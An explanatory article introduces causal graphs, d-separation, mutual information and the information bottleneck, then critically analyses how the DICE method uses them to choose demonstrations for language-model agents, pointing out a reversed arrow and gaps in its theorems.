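# Causal graphs and what language-model agents can carry over from demonstrations to new tasks

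## What is a causal graph, and what is a demonstration to a language-model agent?

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node is a variable and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that acts in steps and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers often show an agent worked examples of other tasks, called demonstrations. They hope it will carry over what is useful, such as searching the likely places first, and leave behind details of the example, such as the pepper being in the second drawer in that house. *DICE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents this hope with a causal graph in which transferable knowledge is a common cause of the demonstration and the agent's next action. How much anyone can conclude from such a graph depends on what the arrows mean and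 how a demonstration reaches the agent.

### An agent and its demonstrations

Suppose an agent in a simulated house must examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. It writes an action, "go to coffeetable 1", and the simulator returns an observation, a line of text listing what is on the table. The list includes paper, so the agent next writes "take paper 2". After more searching, it finds a lamp and writes "use desklamp 1", and the task ends. Tasks of this kind come from ALFWorld, a household text game in which even an expert may need more than 50 steps to finish a task. An agent that makes poor use of its observations gets stuck. In some runs in *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024), a model kept trying to take an object from a place that didn't contain it, until it reached the 50-step limit.

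The usual form of this loop goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who had the model write short thoughts in between its actions. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, put the loop into symbols. Let c be the fixed part of the prompt, meaning the instructions, any demonstrations and the task. Let h_t be the record of thoughts, actions and observations up to step t. The model draws its next thought r and action a from a probability distribution over text that depends on both:

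r_(t+1), a_(t+1) ~ P_LM( · | c, h_t)

The environment then carries out the action and returns the next observation, which adds one step to the record. Wang and colleagues use H_t for everything the agent can see at step t, including any demonstrations.

A demonstration can reach the agent through its prompt. *Towards Autonomous Agents* describes ALFWorld prompts that begin with the line "Here are two examples.", followed by two complete records of household tasks, then "Here is the task." and the new problem. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change, so any change in behaviour comes from the examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

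On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday errands across simulated apps, Gupta and colleagues placed the record of one similar task before the new one. The agent scored 29 points higher than with no examples and 16 points higher than with a fixed, hand-written example. They also tried short excerpts, chosen at each step to match the agent's latest reasoning and placed at the end of the prompt. The excerpts helped too, and they gave the model much less text to process than full records did, since each additional full record added about 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

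An agent can also learn from demonstrations through training. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 records in which a model had answered a question correctly by searching Wikipedia, and trained smaller models to reproduce each whole record from its question alone. Of the four formats they compared, this one worked worst when the smaller models were only prompted with examples, but best after they were trained. A model trained this way needs no examples in its prompt because training on them has already changed its weights.

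### Equations and arrows

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and of some random noise of its own. Take a hospital that treats kidney stones. Let L be the size of a patient's stone, X the treatment and Y whether the patient recovers:

L := f_L(ε_L)

X := f_X(L, ε_X)

Y := f_Y(L, X, ε_Y)

The sign := marks a one-way computation. Changing the stone size can change the treatment, but changing the treatment cannot change the size the stone had on admission. The graph has three nodes, L, X, and Y, with an arrow from each variable on the right-hand side of an equation to the variable on the left. The arrows therefore go from L to X, from L to Y, and from X to Y. The noise terms are usually not drawn.

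*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines the noise terms as independent of one another. If doctors also chose treatments by age, and age affected recovery, then ε_X and ε_Y would both contain age and would no longer be independent, so age would need its own node. The graph must also have no loops. An agent's actions and observations affect each other in turn, but giving each step its own variables (action 1, observation 1, action 2) removes the loop.

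A causal graph makes most of its assumptions by leaving arrows out. According to *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), an arrow marks a possible direct influence, while a missing arrow rules one out. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (Maathuis and Nandy, 2015) gives the example of a voluntary rehabilitation programme for prisoners. In its graph, arrows run from motivation to participation, from participation to social skills, from skills to rearrest, and from motivation to rearrest. There is no arrow from motivation to skills, so the graph assumes that motivation changes a prisoner's skills only by getting the prisoner into the programme. There is also no arrow from participation to rearrest, so the graph assumes that the programme affects rearrest only through skills. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables rules out almost nothing, and each arrow removed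 from it needs a justification.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Three small patterns determine which variables in a graph carry information about which others. All three appear in an example that Kaddour and colleagues take from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of this theory. The season affects the rain and how long a farmer runs the sprinkler, and the rain and the sprinkler both affect how slippery the pavement is.

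Season → rain → slipperiness is a chain. Along this path, the season helps to predict slipperiness only through the rain. Conditioning on the rain, which means updating one's beliefs on its observed value, blocks the path.

The graph sprinkler ← season → rain is a fork, with the season as a common cause. If a farmer waters mostly in the dry months, long sprinkler hours will go with little rain, even though neither affects the other. Conditioning on the season removes this association, so within a single season, sprinkler hours don't help predict rain.

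Sprinkler → slipperiness ← rain is a collider, and here conditioning on the middle variable has the opposite effect. Suppose that, within one season, the sprinkler runs on half the days, it rains independently on half the days, and the pavement is slippery whenever either happens. Knowing whether the sprinkler ran then doesn't help predict rain. Among the slippery days, however, it rained on two thirds. If the sprinkler was off on one of those days, it must have rained, and if it was on, the chance of rain is one half. The two causes become dependent once their common effect is known, even though neither influences the other.

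The general rule for reading independence off a graph is d-separation (the d is for "directional"). Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, define it using paths, which can follow arrows in either direction. Given a set of variables to condition on, a path is open if every collider on it is in the set or has a descendant in the set, and every other node on the path is outside the set. If no path between two variables is open, the set d-separates them, and they are independent once the set's values are known.

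In the farmer's graph, the season d-separates sprinkler from rain. Conditioning on the season blocks the fork, and the collider blocks the remaining path as long as nobody conditions on slipperiness. The clause about descendants matters in practice. If a passer-by slips and breaks an arm, conditioning on the broken arm also opens the collider, because the injury is evidence about the pavement.

If the rule identifies an independence, that independence holds in every distribution the graph can generate, whatever the functions in the equations. Geiger and colleagues cite a proof that the rule identifies every independence shared by all the distributions that fit the graph, so an open path means only that the variables are dependent in at least some of them. In a particular case, two influences may cancel exactly, or an influence may be too small to notice. How strong a dependence is, and whether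 it helps or hurts predictions, depends on the functions and the noise, which the graph does not specify.

### Observing a value and setting it

Conditioning on X = x means looking only at the cases where X happened to equal x. An intervention, written do(X = x), means setting X to x from outside the system. In the equations, X := x replaces the equation that computed X, and the other equations stay the same. In the graph, the intervention removes every arrow into X.

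Kidney stone treatment is an example of how much the two can differ. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) and *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) both analyze data on 700 patients, half of whom had open surgery and half a procedure that needs only a small puncture.

| Recovery rate | Open surgery | Small puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones (357 patients) | 93% of 87 | 87% of 270 |
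| Large stones (343 patients) | 73% of 263 | 69% of 80 |
| Observed, among those who had the treatment | 78% | 83% |
| Calculated, if everyone had the treatment | 83% | 78% |

Surgery did better on small stones and better on large ones, yet it did worse overall. The reason is that surgeons got most of the large stones, which are harder to treat. Stone size is a confounder here, a common cause of the action and the outcome that distorts the comparison. The observed rate weights each stone size by how common it was among patients who had that treatment:

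P(Y | X = x) = Σ_l P(l | x) · P(Y | x, l)

Under an intervention the treatment no longer depends on stone size, so the weights are those of the whole group:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_l P(l) · P(Y | x, l)

For surgery the second sum is 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73, or about 0.83. For the puncture it is 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.69, or about 0.78, so the ranking reverses. The first and second sums use the same 700 patients, and an analyst needs the graph to know which sum to use when deciding which treatment to give.

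In some graphs, X and Y are correlated even though X has no effect on Y. *Directed Information* (2026) gives the smallest example, where a variable Z causes both X and Y and no arrow connects X and Y. Setting X in this graph does not change Y.

Researchers can perform an intervention in an experiment instead of calculating its effect. In the prisoner example, Maathuis and Nandy suppose that 20% of the volunteers were rearrested, compared with 50% of the others. The 20% is a poor forecast for a compulsory programme, since volunteers may be more motivated than most prisoners. If a die roll had decided who took part, the same 20% would have been a fair forecast. Agents are well suited to such experiments because a researcher can put any demonstration in the prompt, run the agent again and compare the results.

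### Different graphs, same data

Without an experiment, data often cannot determine which causal graph is right. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, compare four graphs over three variables. The chain a → b → c, the reversed chain a ← b ← c and the fork a ← b → c can all produce exactly the same distributions, because P(a) · P(b | a) and P(b) · P(a | b) both equal the joint probability of a and b. The collider a → b ← c differs because a and c are independent until b is known.

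Their general result is that two graphs over the same observed variables are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders whose causes are unlinked. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states nearly the same theorem and calls each group of indistinguishable graphs a Markov equivalence class.

The kidney-stone graph links all three pairs of variables, so it has no collider between unlinked causes. By the theorem, every loop-free way of pointing its three arrows fits the 700 patients equally well. In one of these graphs, the treatment affects stone size instead of the reverse. Stone size is then no longer a confounder, so P(Y | do(X = x)) equals the plain observed rate and the puncture becomes the better choice. We can exclude this graph because we know the stones were there before the treatment, but the table doesn't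 contain that information.

For almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions, according to a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues cited in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). Hidden variables increase the number of causal graphs that could fit the data, because two variables may be correlated through an unseen common cause rather than an arrow between them. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) points out that a causal graph looks the same as a purely statistical one, which represents independences but not the effects of interventions. Readers have to learn from the accompanying text which kind of graph they are looking at.

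### Mutual information

D-separation gives a yes or a no. To measure how much one variable reveals about another, researchers use mutual information, and Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, build it up from uncertainty. The entropy H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, in bits:

H(X) = Σ_x P(x) · log₂(1 / P(x))

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and four equally likely outcomes make two bits. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after Y is known. Mutual information is the difference:

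I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose an agent has four equally likely next actions. A hint that always rules out two of them carries one bit of mutual information about the action, a hint that always singles out the right one carries two bits, and an irrelevant hint carries none. Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent. It does not determine whether there is an arrow between two variables, and because it is symmetric, I(X; Y) = I(Y; X), it does not determine which way an arrow points.

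Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y once Z is known, averaged over the values of Z. It can be positive even when X and Y are independent, as in the example of the farmer's pavement. Within one season, sprinkler and rain share zero bits. On slippery days the chance of rain is two thirds, which is 0.92 bits of uncertainty. Learning whether the sprinkler ran reduces this to 0.67 bits on average, so the two causes share 0.25 bits. On the other days there was no rain and the sprinkler didn't run, so they share zero bits. The average over all days is 0.19 bits.

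## How does a causal graph separate what transfers from what does not?

In the *DICE* graph, transferable knowledge has an arrow to the agent's next action and incidental detail does not. Wang and colleagues use this graph to derive a rule for choosing which demonstrations to show an agent. They turn the rule into a working algorithm and offer two theorems to support it. Both the algorithm and the theorems need assumptions that are not in the graph, and one of the proofs reverses one of the graph's arrows.

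### The variables and their arrows

One example in the paper is a question about the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded Ignite! Learning, Inc. The agent can search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer. Its search for the company's full name returns "Could not find". With ordinary demonstrations, the agent then searches for "co-founders of Ignite! Learning, Inc." and "notable figures associated with Ignite! Learning", finds nothing, and answers "unknown" at its eighth action. With demonstrations that DICE selects, it searches for "Ignite! Learning", reads that Neil Bush co-founded the company, searches for Neil Bush, and answers "Barbara Bush".

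Suppose one of those demonstrations recorded a question about a different company, where a search also failed and a shorter name worked. The variables in the graph would then have these values:

| Variable | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| D | The demonstration | The record of the question about the other company |
| TK | Transferable knowledge | "After a failed search, try a shorter name" |
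| ε_D | Incidental detail of the demonstration | The other company's name |
| H_t | What the agent can see at step t | The question about Ignite! Learning and the failed search |
| A_t | The next action | Search for "Ignite! Learning" |
| ε_t | Detail of the current task only | The title of this company's page has no "Inc." |

Written as equations, the graph is:

D := f_D(TK, ε_D)

A_t := f_A(TK, H_t, ε_t)

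The graph has no arrow from ε_D to A_t because the other company's name should not affect what to search for now. It also has no arrow from D to A_t or H_t, which is odd because H_t is supposed to include the demonstrations, and a language model computes its next action from that text. Without an arrow from D to H_t to represent this, changing the demonstration in the graph would not change the action.

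The paper also describes TK in two ways, as the part of D that is useful for the current decision and as a common cause of D and A_t. A part of D can be extracted from it, whereas a cause of D has to come before it. One of the theorems depends on which description is right.

In this graph, ε_D and A_t are independent until the agent sees a demonstration, because the collider at D blocks the only path between them, ε_D → D ← TK → A_t. Putting D in the prompt amounts to conditioning on it, which opens the path. In the example, the shorter name may have worked because shorter names usually work, or because of something peculiar to that company's page. Once the record is known, evidence for either explanation is evidence against the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that incidental details can now influence the action, and that this helps explain why badly chosen demonstrations make agents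 worse, although an open path alone doesn't establish harm.

### The information bottleneck

To limit the influence of incidental detail, Wang and colleagues turn to the information bottleneck, a method for summarising data so that the summary keeps what helps to predict something else. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, introduced it with the example of speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than a sound recording, yet it can keep everything about which words the speaker used. If X is the recording, Y the words and T a summary of X, the method looks for the way of summarising that minimises

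I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y)

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the recording. The second is the number of bits it keeps about the words, multiplied by a weight β. Without the second term, the best summary would be blank, since throwing away details always lowers the first term. As β grows, the best summary becomes more detailed.

For an agent, X is the demonstration, T is the summary of its transferable knowledge and Y is the next action. Suppose a demonstration contains four bits of information, where one bit determines which of two actions is right and the other three are irrelevant to that choice.

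| What the summary keeps | I(D; TK) | I(TK; A_t) | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the useful bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 2 the summary with only the useful bit is best, and at β = 1 it ties with the blank one. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* that no summary does better than a blank one when β is 1 or less. In practice β may have to be much larger. They trained a model to tell handwritten 0s from 1s after flipping a fifth of the labels at random, and it learned nothing when β was below 3.25.

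The selection rule in *DICE* gives each candidate demonstration d a score and picks the lowest:

J = I(d; TK) − β · I(TK; A_t)

The first term is meant to penalise details that don't generalise, and the second to reward knowledge that predicts the next action. In the graph, the rule should strengthen TK → A_t and weaken the path from ε_D.

Tishby and colleagues keep the data fixed and search over ways of summarising it, whereas DICE uses the same formula but keeps the summariser fixed and searches over individual demonstrations. This is a problem because mutual information is an average over the values a variable can take. A single record has no entropy, so taken literally, both terms would be zero for every candidate. They have a useful value only if d stands for a random draw from some population of similar records.

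The rule also doesn't measure success. Wang and colleagues aim to maximise the agent's expected reward, but I(TK; A_t) would also be large if a demonstration reliably led the agent to a wrong action. The rule serves its purpose only if A_t means the right action rather than whatever the agent does next.

### From the rule to a working algorithm

DICE starts with a pool of complete records, which Wang and colleagues collected by running an ordinary agent on a small set of tasks and keeping only its successes. At each step of a new task, DICE replaces the demonstrations in the prompt with a new selection from the pool. It cannot compute J exactly for each candidate. *MemCoRe* (2026), which applies the same bottleneck to an agent's memory, also calls mutual information in text space intractable. DICE therefore replaces the rule with one that is easier to compute.

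A small language model, gemma-2-2b-it, reads each record and summarises its transferable knowledge as TK_d. Wang and colleagues treat this model as a channel of fixed capacity and infer that I(d; TK_d) is the same for every demonstration, so they drop the term. But capacity is the most information a channel can carry, and some kinds of record may use far less of it. For example, the summaries of a three-step record and a fifty-step record may not be equally informative. Dropping the term also removes the penalty on incidental detail, leaving only the instruction to maximise I(TK_d; A_t).

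The next action isn't known yet, so DICE replaces A_t with TK_t, a summary of the knowledge needed at that point. The same small model writes TK_t from the agent's current context. After a "Could not find" message, for example, TK_t might be about recovering from a failed search.

This substitute is sensible, but it conflicts with the graph. The collider at A_t blocks the only path between H_t and TK, which is H_t → A_t ← TK. If the graph were right, a summary of the current context would be independent of a summary of a demonstration, and I(TK_d; TK_t) would be zero for every candidate. The algorithm needs a connection that the graph lacks, such as a common cause of the recorded situation and the current one.

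To estimate I(TK_d; TK_t), DICE uses InfoNCE, a formula from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). The idea is to test how well a scoring function can pick an item's true partner out of N candidates. If it does well on average, the partners must share a lot of information, and log N minus the average loss gives a lower bound on how much. DICE scores each demonstration with one term of this kind:

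log [ exp(sim(TK_d, TK_t)) / Σ_d' exp(sim(TK_d', TK_t)) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the vectors that represent two summaries. The sum runs over the whole pool, so it is the same for every candidate, and the logarithm and exponential preserve the order. DICE therefore ranks demonstrations by the cosine similarity between their summaries and the summary of the current situation.

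This similarity is a poor measure of mutual information. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that InfoNCE underestimates mutual information even with a perfect scoring function. When the true value is 2 bits, the estimate cannot exceed about 1.19 bits with four candidates or 1.93 with 64. Because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, using it also caps the estimate at about 2.9 bits, however many candidates there are.

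According to Ryu and colleagues, a scoring function trained on InfoNCE approaches the ratio p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)), multiplied by a factor that depends only on y. If y is TK_t, that factor is the same for every demonstration, so a well-trained function would rank demonstrations by how strongly each is associated with the current situation, even though its scores don't measure that association exactly. DICE uses cosine similarity without any training, and only experiments can show whether this gives the same order.

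### What the code keeps of the graph

DICE uses the summaries only to rank the demonstrations, then puts the complete records of the chosen ones in the prompt. In the example, the agent sees the other company's name along with the useful lesson, so conditioning on D opens the same path as before. The code does not represent ε_D, test for independence or perform an intervention.

The remaining advice is to compare records by their lessons instead of their wording, and to compare them again at every step. That advice may well be good, since agents with DICE scored higher than the same agents without it on all three benchmarks in the paper. But a programmer could write the same code from the ordinary idea that similar situations make good examples.

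A different approach would measure what happens to the agent's decisions when a piece of context disappears. Dixit, Bastos and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, do this for the steps in an agent's own history, which they shorten when it grows too long. They define the usefulness of a past step s as the difference between two probability distributions over what the agent will do next, one given the full history H and one given the history without s:

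U(s) = D_KL( P(Y | H, g) ‖ P(Y | H without s, g) )

Y is the agent's future behaviour, g is the agent's goal, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. U(s) has a value for a single step in a single history, unlike the terms in J. The average of U(s) is a conditional mutual information, which connects U(s) to the bottleneck.

Computing U(s) directly would also take a lot of compute, so *FOCUS* has a smaller model write several plans for the rest of the task and list the past steps each plan depends on. It keeps the steps that the plans cite often, then checks the others for any whose loss might cause the agent to repeat a mistake. The method still relies on a model's judgment of which steps matter, because it counts citations instead of removing each step and comparing the results. A demonstration can closely resemble the current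 situation without being useful, for example when the agent already knows what to do.

### Two bounds on the generalisation gap

Wang and colleagues support their rule with two theorems about the generalisation gap, the difference between a predictor's average loss on new examples and its average loss on the n examples used to train it. In their notation, ℓ is the loss, f the predictor, and T a summary of the input X:

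Δ = E[ℓ(f(T), Y)] − (1/n) · Σ_i ℓ(f(t_i), y_i)

The first theorem holds if the method of summarising is fixed independently of the training data:

Δ ≤ Õ( √( (I(X; T) + 1) / n ) )

The symbol Õ hides constants and slowly growing factors. Let D be a demonstration and TK its transferable knowledge. If an agent uses the whole demonstration, the numerator of the bound contains I(D; D) = H(D). A summary that omits anything makes this term smaller, which lowers the bound. Wang and colleagues infer that the gap itself is also no larger (Δ(TK) ≤ Δ(D)).

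That doesn't follow, because if one gap is at most 0.3 and another at most 0.2, the first may still be 0.05 and the second 0.15. A small gap also doesn't guarantee good performance, since an agent that fails every training task and every new task has a gap of zero. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, the source of the second theorem, that controlling the expected loss also requires a low training loss. They describe the bottleneck as one way to control generalisation error, "not the only or necessary way".

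The bound also shrinks regardless of which information the summary omits. If "try a shorter name" and the other company's name contain equally many bits, omitting either one and keeping the other tightens the bound by the same amount. A blank summary makes the bound as small as possible. The theorem therefore supports compression in general, but gives no reason to keep what transfers.

It is also unclear what n would be. The theorem concerns a predictor, with n independent training examples and the new examples all drawn from one distribution. DICE trains no predictor, and an agent has only a few demonstrations in its prompt. The steps within a record are not independent, since each depends on the ones before. In the experiments, the pool and the test tasks came from the same benchmarks, so treating them as draws from one distribution is defensible. But the paper applies the theorem to an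 agent that must solve "a different, unseen task". If new tasks come from a different distribution, the theorem does not apply to the agent's performance on them.

One condition does seem to be met, because the gemma model was already trained and nobody adjusted it to the pool. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that if it had learned to summarise from the same examples, the bound would need another term for how much it had absorbed from them.

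The second theorem replaces I(X; T) with the information that T keeps about X beyond what Y already reveals:

Δ ≤ Õ( √( I(X; T | Y) / n ) )

This is an improvement in principle because a summary can keep everything relevant and still bring the numerator to zero. However, the numerator in Kawaguchi and colleagues' version is I(X; T | Y) + 1. Without the 1, the bound would imply that a predictor that ignores its input can never do better on its training examples than on new ones. But suppose a predictor always gives the same answer and is right half the time. With a single training example, it has an even chance of being right on that example, and its training accuracy would then exceed its accuracy on new examples by one half. Restoring the 1 doesn't change which of two demonstrations has the smaller bound, so the comparison in *DICE* still holds.

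### The arrow between the demonstration and the knowledge

To connect the second theorem to their selection rule, Wang and colleagues set β = 1 and write

J = I(d; TK) − I(TK; A_t) = I(d; TK | A_t)

If this were right, the demonstration with the lowest J would also have the smallest bound. The chain rule for mutual information provides a check. The information that TK carries about d and A_t together is the same whichever of the two is counted first:

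I(TK; A_t) + I(TK; d | A_t) = I(TK; d) + I(TK; A_t | d)

Rearranging gives

I(d; TK) − I(TK; A_t) = I(d; TK | A_t) − I(TK; A_t | d)

The equation in *DICE* lacks the last term. That term is zero exactly when TK and A_t are independent given d, so the equation holds only in that case.

In the graph, an arrow runs directly from TK to A_t, and conditioning on d cannot block it. Suppose the right response to a failed search is equally likely to be shortening the name or looking for a related page, and TK determines which. The right next action then reveals TK completely, so I(TK; A_t) is 1 bit. Suppose also that only half the demonstrations contain a failed search, and the others reveal nothing about TK. Then I(d; TK) is half a bit and J is minus half a bit. But I(d; TK | A_t) is zero, and conditional mutual information can never be negative. The missing half bit comes from the uninformative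 demonstrations, where TK still provides information about the action. The discrepancy would disappear if every demonstration revealed TK completely, but the graph doesn't require that.

The equation is correct in a different graph. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) derives it for a summary Z of data X, used to predict Y, under the assumption Z ← X ↔ Y. Z depends only on X and independent noise, so it adds no information about Y once X is known. The gemma summaries fit this description because the model writes each one from a record without seeing the action that follows. The corresponding graph for *DICE* would have an arrow from D to TK.

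The graph and the proof therefore use opposite arrows between D and TK. With the proof's arrow, the path ε_D → D → TK is a chain, so D is no longer a collider on it and the argument that motivated the method no longer applies. In a footnote to the original method, Tishby and colleagues warned that their summary is not a hidden variable in a model of the data, and that a different independence would hold if it were. TK is such a hidden variable in the graph of *DICE*.

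Giving the two things separate names would remove the contradiction. Let TK be the hidden common cause and S the summary that the small model writes:

S ← D ← TK → A_t

In this graph D blocks the only path between S and A_t, so I(d; S) − I(S; A_t) does equal I(d; S | A_t). D is also still a collider. But the bound now applies to S, and a blank S would still achieve the lowest possible score at β = 1. The assumption that every summary carries the same positive amount of information about its record rules out blank summaries, so it matters much more than its brief mention in the algorithm suggests. Only an experiment could measure how much of TK a summary contains.

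## Does the graph show that irrelevant details in a demonstration do harm?

Putting a demonstration in the prompt opens a path from its incidental details to the agent's next action, as Wang and colleagues argue. They also argue that this path can make demonstrations harmful. Whether it does depends on what the agent does with the details, as a small example with exact numbers shows.

### Two coins and a failed search

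Suppose a demonstration records a search for a company that failed under the company's full name. The searcher then tried a shorter name, which either worked (D = 1) or didn't (D = 0). It could have worked for either of two reasons. Shorter names may work in general in this search tool (TK = 1), or this company's page may have had a quirk, such as an extra link from the short name (ε_D = 1). Let both be independent fair coins:

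D := TK OR ε_D

The agent's own search has now failed. It should shorten the name if TK = 1 and look for a related page if TK = 0, so the right action equals TK.

Before seeing the demonstration, the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about the right action. The shorter name works in three quarters of demonstrations, and TK is 1 in two thirds of those, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. In the remaining quarter the shorter name fails, so TK must be 0 and no uncertainty remains. The average uncertainty after seeing D is therefore 0.75 × 0.92, or 0.69 bits.

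Suppose the record also shows whether the page had the quirk. Half the time it didn't, so D equals TK and the agent knows the right action. The other half of the time, the shorter name would have worked anyway, so the agent learns nothing from the demonstration and the full bit of uncertainty remains. The average uncertainty about the right action is therefore 0.5 bits, which is 0.19 bits less than with the demonstration alone. Without the demonstration, the incidental detail would not have reduced that uncertainty at all.

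This gain comes through the path the collider opens. An ideal predictor, one that has the true probabilities and updates correctly, uses the quirk to discount the demonstration.

A worse agent might copy the detail, shortening the name whenever the demonstrated page had the quirk. Since ε_D is independent of the right action, this agent is right half the time, no better than chance. An agent that copied the outcome D instead would be right three quarters of the time. When D = 1, the agent that copies the detail is right only a third of the time, because a quirk is then evidence against the general rule.

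The dependence can also disappear while the harm remains. Suppose every record ends with a note that gives the value of TK, such as "shorter names usually work here". Given the note, the quirk adds no information about the right action, even though D is still a collider. But an agent that copies the quirk is still right only half the time.

| What the record shows | Bits the quirk adds | Ideal predictor is right | Agent that copies the quirk is right |
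|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome and the quirk | 0.19 | 75% | 50% |
| The outcome, the quirk and the lesson | 0 | 100% | 50% |

The copying agent does equally badly in both rows, so its trouble doesn't come from the dependence that the collider creates.

### When more evidence cannot hurt

The ideal predictor's gain is an instance of a general theorem. Suppose an agent chooses an action a and receives a payoff u(a, Y) that depends on an unknown Y. Its best expected payoff after seeing D is never more than its best expected payoff after seeing both D and ε_D:

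E[ max_a E[u(a, Y) | D] ] ≤ E[ max_a E[u(a, Y) | D, ε_D] ]

This is because the agent could always ignore ε_D and choose as before. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) calls this "More information always helps" and connects it to convexity. The expected payoff from acting optimally is a convex function of the agent's beliefs. The beliefs the agent might hold after seeing new evidence average out to its old beliefs, so its payoff with the evidence is, on average, at least its payoff without it.

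The same holds for forecasts. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on the probability it gave to what happened, and the rule is proper if reporting its true beliefs gives the forecaster the highest expected score. According to *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), when forecasters start from the same prior beliefs, the one with more information has the higher expected score under a proper scoring rule.

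*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the size of the gain as a divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones, which for the logarithmic score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, a predictor that has seen the shorter name work gives TK = 1 a probability of two thirds. Learning that there was no quirk raises this probability to 1, a gain of 0.585 bits. Learning that there was a quirk lowers it to a half, a gain of 0.085 bits. The shorter name works without a quirk in a quarter of all cases and with one in half of them, so the average gain is again 0.19 bits.

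A better forecast doesn't always lead to a better action. The ideal predictor is right 75% of the time with or without information about the quirk, because copying D is already a best guess. But suppose a right action earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and the agent can instead consult a help page for a guaranteed 0.7 points. Without the information, the agent consults the page whenever D = 1 and averages 0.775 points, while with it the agent consults the page only after a quirk and averages 0.85.

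A language-model agent may well fail to meet the theorem's conditions. Its probabilities must match how tasks and demonstrations arise, it must update them correctly and choose the best action, and reading the extra evidence must carry no penalty. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. For example, if TK and ε_D are both 1, learning about the quirk lowers the probability the predictor gives to the truth from two thirds to a half.

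An irrelevant detail does no harm, on average, to an agent that meets these conditions. The causal graph is the same whether or not the agent meets them, so the graph alone can't show that irrelevant details do harm.

### Bias in estimating an effect

Epidemiologists do have good reason to worry about colliders. Luque-Fernandez, Schomaker and colleagues (2018), in *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data*, simulated patients whose blood pressure depends on their age and on how much sodium they eat. Sodium and blood pressure both raise the amount of protein in the urine:

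pressure := 1.05 · sodium + 2 · age + noise

protein := 2 · pressure + 2.8 · sodium + noise

To estimate the effect of sodium on blood pressure, an analyst should control for age, which is a confounder, but not for protein, which is a collider. The equations imply that adding protein to the regression changes sodium's coefficient from 1.05 to about −0.9, so salt appears to lower blood pressure. Among people of the same age and protein level, those who eat more salt tend to have lower blood pressure, because otherwise their protein would be higher.

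Yet the regression that includes protein predicts blood pressure much better. By the same equations, the variance of its errors falls from 1 to 0.2. Luque-Fernandez and colleagues accept using a collider for prediction, and say that whether to adjust for one depends on the aim of the analysis.

*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) also distinguishes predictive effects from causal ones, and discusses whether a mother's smoking could benefit babies of low birth weight. More plausibly, small babies of non-smokers are more often small for other reasons, which can be more dangerous than smoking.

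The agent is like someone predicting blood pressure. It needs to choose the right action and can use any evidence about which action that is, including evidence that comes through a collider. Collider bias would be a problem for a researcher who studied the records to find out why shorter names work. The DICE pool contains only successes, so in the coin example every record would have D = 1. Among those records, the general rule that shorter names work holds in every case without a quirk but in only half the cases with one. The researcher might wrongly conclude that quirks on individual pages stop the rule from working.

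Wang and colleagues call the opened path, ε_D → D ← TK → A_t, a "backdoor path". In effect estimation, a back-door path from a cause to an outcome starts with an arrow into the cause. This path starts with an arrow out of ε_D, so it doesn't qualify. The graph does contain a back-door path from the demonstration to the action, D ← TK → A_t, which an analyst estimating the effect of D on A_t would want to block. But in this graph, a demonstration carries information about the right action only through that path, so blocking it would leave the agent with nothing to learn from the demonstration.

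### The right action and the model's action

Much of the confusion comes from A_t, which can mean either the correct next action or the action the model produces. The two need different graphs, so let A* be the correct action and A_t the model's action.

The arrows in *DICE* suit A*. Transferable knowledge affects both the demonstration and the correct action, and the demonstration has no arrow to the correct action. Setting D from outside therefore changes nothing about A*:

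P(A* | do(D = d)) = P(A*)

In the coin example, a genuine success raises the probability that shortening the name is correct from a half to two thirds. A forged record of a success leaves it at a half, because writing that a shorter name worked doesn't alter the search tool.

Wang and colleagues, however, define A_t as the agent's next action. With that definition, the same equation would be P(A_t | do(D = d)) = P(A_t), which means that the choice of demonstration has no effect on the agent's next action. A method for choosing demonstrations would then have no purpose.

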